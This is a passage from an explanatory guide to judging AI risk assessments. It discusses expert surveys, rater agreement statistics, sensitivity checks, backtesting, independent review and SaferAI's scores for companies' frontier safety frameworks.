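Something similar may have happened in the survey. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the experts differed. With 120 raters, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points between individual answers. That is larger than the average of 21.5%, and nobody can answer below zero, so there were probably many low answers and some very high ones. The median is therefore likely to be well below the average. The researchers confirm that experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe.

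The estimates for the 18 risks can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe either. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if a single chain of events would set off all of them. The survey had no question about how the risks are related, and some of them overlap. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

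#### How to use the result

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges most of these limits. It describes the percentages as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. It also notes that experts may have imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic" safeguards, and that the experts did not judge which safeguards would work.

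The public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. In one headline, 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The sentence below attributes this to the experts, but people are more likely to repeat the headline. According to the page, most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. The paper's examples are American guidelines for dams, where engineers can study the structure and the people living downstream. Limits of that sort are a poor match for an average of beliefs about many kinds of harm.

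The survey is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Weapons and cyberattacks, as well as power centralisation, ranked near the top both when specialists rated severity and when all 272 participants chose their three main concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity, so its priority depends on the question asked. Small differences in rank mean little, because the average severity of the top five risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

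### When to ask for a number, and when to report a range

Before convening a panel, an organisation should check whether it could measure the quantity instead, as the agency can with missed errors. Elicitation makes more sense for the faulty update, because the aim is to assess the risk before one happens.

A rough estimate can be enough if every plausible answer leads to the same decision. After their discussion, the agency's three experts had best guesses of 1%, 2% and 4%. These are all far above the board's limit of 0.1% a year, so using the average or the median makes no difference to the decision. Even the bottom of the engineer's stretched range, 0.25%, is above the limit.

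If the experts fall into two camps, the agency should report both. A reader would learn more from this account of the Cybench pilot than from an average of 58%:

Three specialists put the chance at 70–75% because the model would supply skills that many criminals lack. Two put it at 38% because real attacks involve connected problems that the puzzles leave out. A trial with realistic tasks would show which group's estimate is closer.

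Someone who needs a number for a risk model can run the model once with 38% and once with 72%, the average for Group A. If the same safeguard comes out best both times, the disagreement doesn't have to delay the decision. If the best safeguard changes, the money for a larger panel would be better spent on the trial.

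## Checking whether an assessment can be trusted

The person who has to act on a risk assessment often had no part in making it. At the agency, this might be a board member reading the report three weeks before a launch. She can't redo the work, but she can ask whether other assessors would reach the same result, whether it holds when the assumptions change slightly, whether it agrees with what later happened, and whether anyone independent has examined it.

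### Would other assessors reach the same result?

Suppose the engineer and the caseworker separately rate the agency's forty hazards as "serious" or "minor".

| | Caseworker: serious | Caseworker: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer: serious** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Engineer: minor** | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| **Total** | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The two raters agree on 32 of the 40 hazards, or 80%, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If each had picked ten serious hazards at random, both would say "serious" 6.25% of the time (25% × 25%) and "minor" 56.25% of the time (75% × 75%), so they would agree 62.5% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

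```
kappa = (80% − 62.5%) / (100% − 62.5%) = 0.47
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.47 is "moderate".

The correction matters most when one rating is rare. If each rater calls only two of the 40 hazards serious, and they choose different ones, they agree on 36, or 90%. Yet they disagree about every hazard that either considers serious, and kappa is −0.05. Similarly, in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judging whether chatbots referred explicitly to a relationship with the user agreed almost 96% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, was only 0.10. Alpha also works with more than two raters or with missing ratings, whereas *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that Cohen's kappa is valid only for two fixed raters.

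When researchers calculate kappa for a scale with several levels, they can give partial credit for near misses, and the amount of credit changes the result. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two people rated seven items on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.53 with no partial credit, 0.63 with some and 0.74 with more. The researchers had chosen the most generous version before comparing any ratings, which is good practice. But with only seven items, agreement on one more would have raised kappa from 0.74 to 0.87, so the table of ratings is more informative than kappa.

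### What studies of AI ratings have found

Agreement on AI ratings varies widely and seems to depend on what people are rating. Volunteers in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) rated reports on AI models in seven categories of social impact. Pairs of volunteers gave the same rating in 85% of 390 cases, with an alpha of 0.75 for reports from a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), raters assessed 25 threats to a payment system for AI agents. The researchers converted their answers into AIVSS severity bands, which matched 92% of the time. Alpha was 0.80, but its plausible range was 0.52 to 0.98.

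Two assessors in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were almost always within one level of each other. Most disagreements arose when a document described a control but the assessors had no separate evidence to inspect, such as an automatic check that blocks unsafe code.

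Agreement was worst on the judgements closest to a risk assessment. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and their agreement (alpha) was about zero for both the likelihood and the severity of harm. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses, and did so consistently, because they followed different clinical approaches.

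These studies are small and use different scales, but together they suggest that assessors agree fairly well about things they can look up and much less about how likely or severe a harm is. A board member should therefore be wary of a likelihood rating from a single assessor. She can ask two teams separately whether they would launch the system and why, though she can't calculate kappa for two written judgements.

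### Murphy and Matthews's observable factors

If people agree more about facts, assessors could collect facts and derive the ratings from them. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes 64 "observable factors" in seven categories, divided into those that affect likelihood and those that affect impact. An assessor would check whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the use is new, how diverse the affected people are and how often bias incidents have happened before, rather than estimate the chance of such an incident directly.

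One rule of thumb starts each rating at 1 and adds a level for every relevant factor. For example, if a system with many users could expose data that is very sensitive and very valuable, its impact is at least 4 out of 5. The ratings then go into a formula that also includes control effectiveness, rated from 1 to 5.

```
Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)
```

Under the proposal, different departments can answer the questions they know about, and after an incident a reviewer can see which factor the team got wrong. The security study gives the idea some support, since its assessors had the most trouble where they had nothing concrete to inspect.

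The arithmetic is weaker. A system with four relevant factors gets the top rating of 5, the same as a system with eight. One overlapping factor can raise a rating by a whole level, although Murphy and Matthews say that small overlaps between factors hardly affect the result. A control with the lowest rating still cuts the score by a fifth, and one with the highest rating cuts it to zero, even though no control removes a risk entirely.

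Assessors still have to decide which factors are relevant and what counts as "many" users. Murphy and Matthews expect their method to make ratings more consistent, but they report no test of this and acknowledge that it needs one.

### Agreement and accuracy

Even if a trial showed high agreement, the ratings could be wrong because the assessors relied on the same misleading evidence. At the agency, two assessors might both find a caseworker's signature on every draft and rate this control 4 out of 5, which cuts the risk score by 80%. But caseworkers don't compare the dates with the case file, so the control should be rated 1 for wrong deadlines, which makes the correct risk score four times as high.

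Disagreement between assessors is more informative than agreement. If two assessors agree on 60% of ratings, and each rating has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong about the other 40%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. Low agreement therefore limits how accurate a method can be. High agreement doesn't show that the method is accurate, since both assessors can be wrong. Murray and colleagues make the same point about comparing two independent estimates.

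If a board rewards agreement, assessors may agree more often without making the assessment more trustworthy, for example by rating everything "medium" or by talking to each other before they answer.

### Does a small change reverse the conclusion?

Suppose the report advises against hiring an extra checker, who would cost £30,000 a year and prevent 150 losses of £150 each, or £22,500 in total. The advice reverses if the average loss is more than £200. The board member should ask how the team arrived at £150, and needn't worry about an input that would have to change tenfold to reverse the advice.

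She can test other forms of assessment in the same way. If a written judgement calls a risk minor because claimants read the leaflet, she can ask how serious the risk would be if they didn't. She can also change one doubtful answer used to assign a tier, or move one rating in a grid by a level, and see whether the result changes.

Jackson and colleagues suggest also checking numerical models with Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If different experts' figures put the inputs in roughly the same order of importance, the model is at least coherent. Murray and colleagues tried a simpler check on their simulated specialists, using two benchmarks that measure similar abilities. The resulting uplift estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This agreement is a reassuring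 sign of consistency, but the same language model produced both sets of estimates.

A stable result can still be wrong because the model leaves something out. For example, varying the inputs of the agency's one-line formula would never reveal the extra cost of complicated cases, because the formula has no input for them.

### Does it agree with what later happened?

Backtesting means comparing a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. An analyst can give the model only the information available before a chosen date and check its predictions for the following period, or make predictions now and wait for the outcomes. If the agency predicted 60 to 600 losses and counts 900, something in the estimate was wrong. If it counts 250, the estimate has passed one test, though a much wider range would have passed too.

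If the agency relies on complaints to count losses, it might find 40 and conclude that the estimate was too high, even though most claimants never complained. Rechecking a random sample of letters would give a more accurate figure.

Four problems make backtesting much harder for catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

**Few incidents.** The catastrophes that the models describe haven't happened, and Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented. Years without an incident are weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years without a faulty update are 90% likely if the annual chance of one is 1%, and still 35% likely if it is 10%.

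After a cyberattack, investigators may not know whether the attackers used AI or whether it made a difference. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it.

**Uneven reporting.** Estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and developers may publicise good results more readily than failures. An apparent rise in attacks could therefore reflect better reporting rather than more attacks.

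If attacks rise from 200 to 300 a year, AI added 100 only if there would still have been 200 without it. This baseline becomes harder to estimate as more attackers use AI.

Murray and colleagues add that AI capabilities and attack statistics are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to link a trend to a particular level of capability. They hope to publish predictions before trials that compare people working with and without an AI model. Suppose a risk model predicts that AI raises novices' success at one step from 25% to 45%. If a trial with 100 people in each group finds 25 successes without AI and 30 with it, the predicted 45% is probably too high. The trial would not show how many people want to carry out an attack.

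Some predicted effects are large enough to check against ordinary records. One of SaferAI's models predicts that double-extortion ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them, will rise substantially once AI systems solve almost all of BountyBench. Security firms should be able to see that rise. If AI systems reach that level and security firms don't see it, the model needs revising.

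### Has anyone independent examined it?

An outside reviewer can find mistakes that the authors have stopped noticing, but a review is only useful if the reviewer would notice an error. To test its reviewer, SaferAI falsified three estimates from a ransomware scenario and rewrote the reasons given for them to match the false numbers.

| Step in the attack | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's reaction |
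|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's systems | 50% | 85% | A little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The expert objected to all three false values, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. One reviewer is too few to show that, because someone who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. The researchers had also warned him that the scenario might contain false values, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't expect. Two of his three objections were mild. The researchers don't report how many of the nine genuine estimates he also criticised, and a reviewer who objected to every estimate would have caught all three errors too.

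A better test would use several reviewers, give them no specific warning, include both small and large errors, and count false alarms. Even then, it would measure only whether reviewers notice wrong numbers, not whether they notice missing scenarios, which are harder to spot.

Independence also depends on who pays. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that an organisation shouldn't audit an AI developer after selling it services. They favoured having developers build the basic risk models and having outsiders use their own information to challenge those models. One proposal is to assign evaluators at random, so that a company can't choose a lenient one.

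Reviewers need access as well. METR's reviewers formed a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the public couldn't see. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the general findings are public and only trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. The board member should ask what the reviewers saw, whether they gathered their own evidence, and whether the assessment's authors could have stopped them from publishing.

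### Testing a score for companies' safety frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI published scores for the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies on 65 criteria. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, weighted the criteria, and grouped them into four areas that each count for a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

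| Company | Overall | Governance | Risk modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 18% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 15% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 13% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 9% |

The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score achieved on each criterion would have reached 54%, so part of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting practices that others already use.

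Risk modelling is part of risk identification and counts for 10% of the total. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. No company published the probability or severity of the scenarios it modelled, or stated the risk it would accept as a combination of the two. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability.

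**Would others give the same scores?** One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. No two people appear to have scored the same documents independently, so there is no kappa, a statistic that measures agreement between scorers. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can challenge each one.

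Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, while others also consider research and model documentation. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which covers a wider range of practices, also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). A second team could also apply *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria.

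Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point, which a small change in weights or scores could erase. OpenAI would lead if governance counted for less than about 19% instead of 25%, with the other areas sharing the rest equally. One criterion covers whether a company uses and publishes risk models for all its risk areas. Raising OpenAI's score on it from 25% to 50% would add one point to its total and close the gap. The order of the top two therefore means little. Anthropic's lead over G42 is more secure because Anthropic scored higher in all four areas.

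Nobody has shown that the scores predict safety. The criteria cover whether a company describes a process, and a company can describe one well without following it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also saw a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice. A company with good internal practices but a short document would score too low.

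**How independent is it?** SaferAI doesn't develop the models, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that it helped G42 write the framework that came third. The study's criteria come from a 2025 framework by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the study. The scores therefore partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's view of good risk management.

The evaluation is most useful as a detailed list of what companies had and hadn't promised. Part of it is out of date because Anthropic replaced the document in February 2026 and removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

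### Warning signs

| Form | Be suspicious if |
|---|---|
| Words | The conclusion would be true whatever happened; nobody has written down what would change it; all the evidence comes from the team that wants to launch |
| Tiers | The result is just inside a boundary; unknown answers count in the system's favour; only the project team answered the questions |
| Grids | The event or the period is missing; the original estimates have disappeared; one assessor chose all the ratings |
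| Numerical models | There is a single figure with no range; nobody can name the input that matters most; no prediction can be checked within a year or two |
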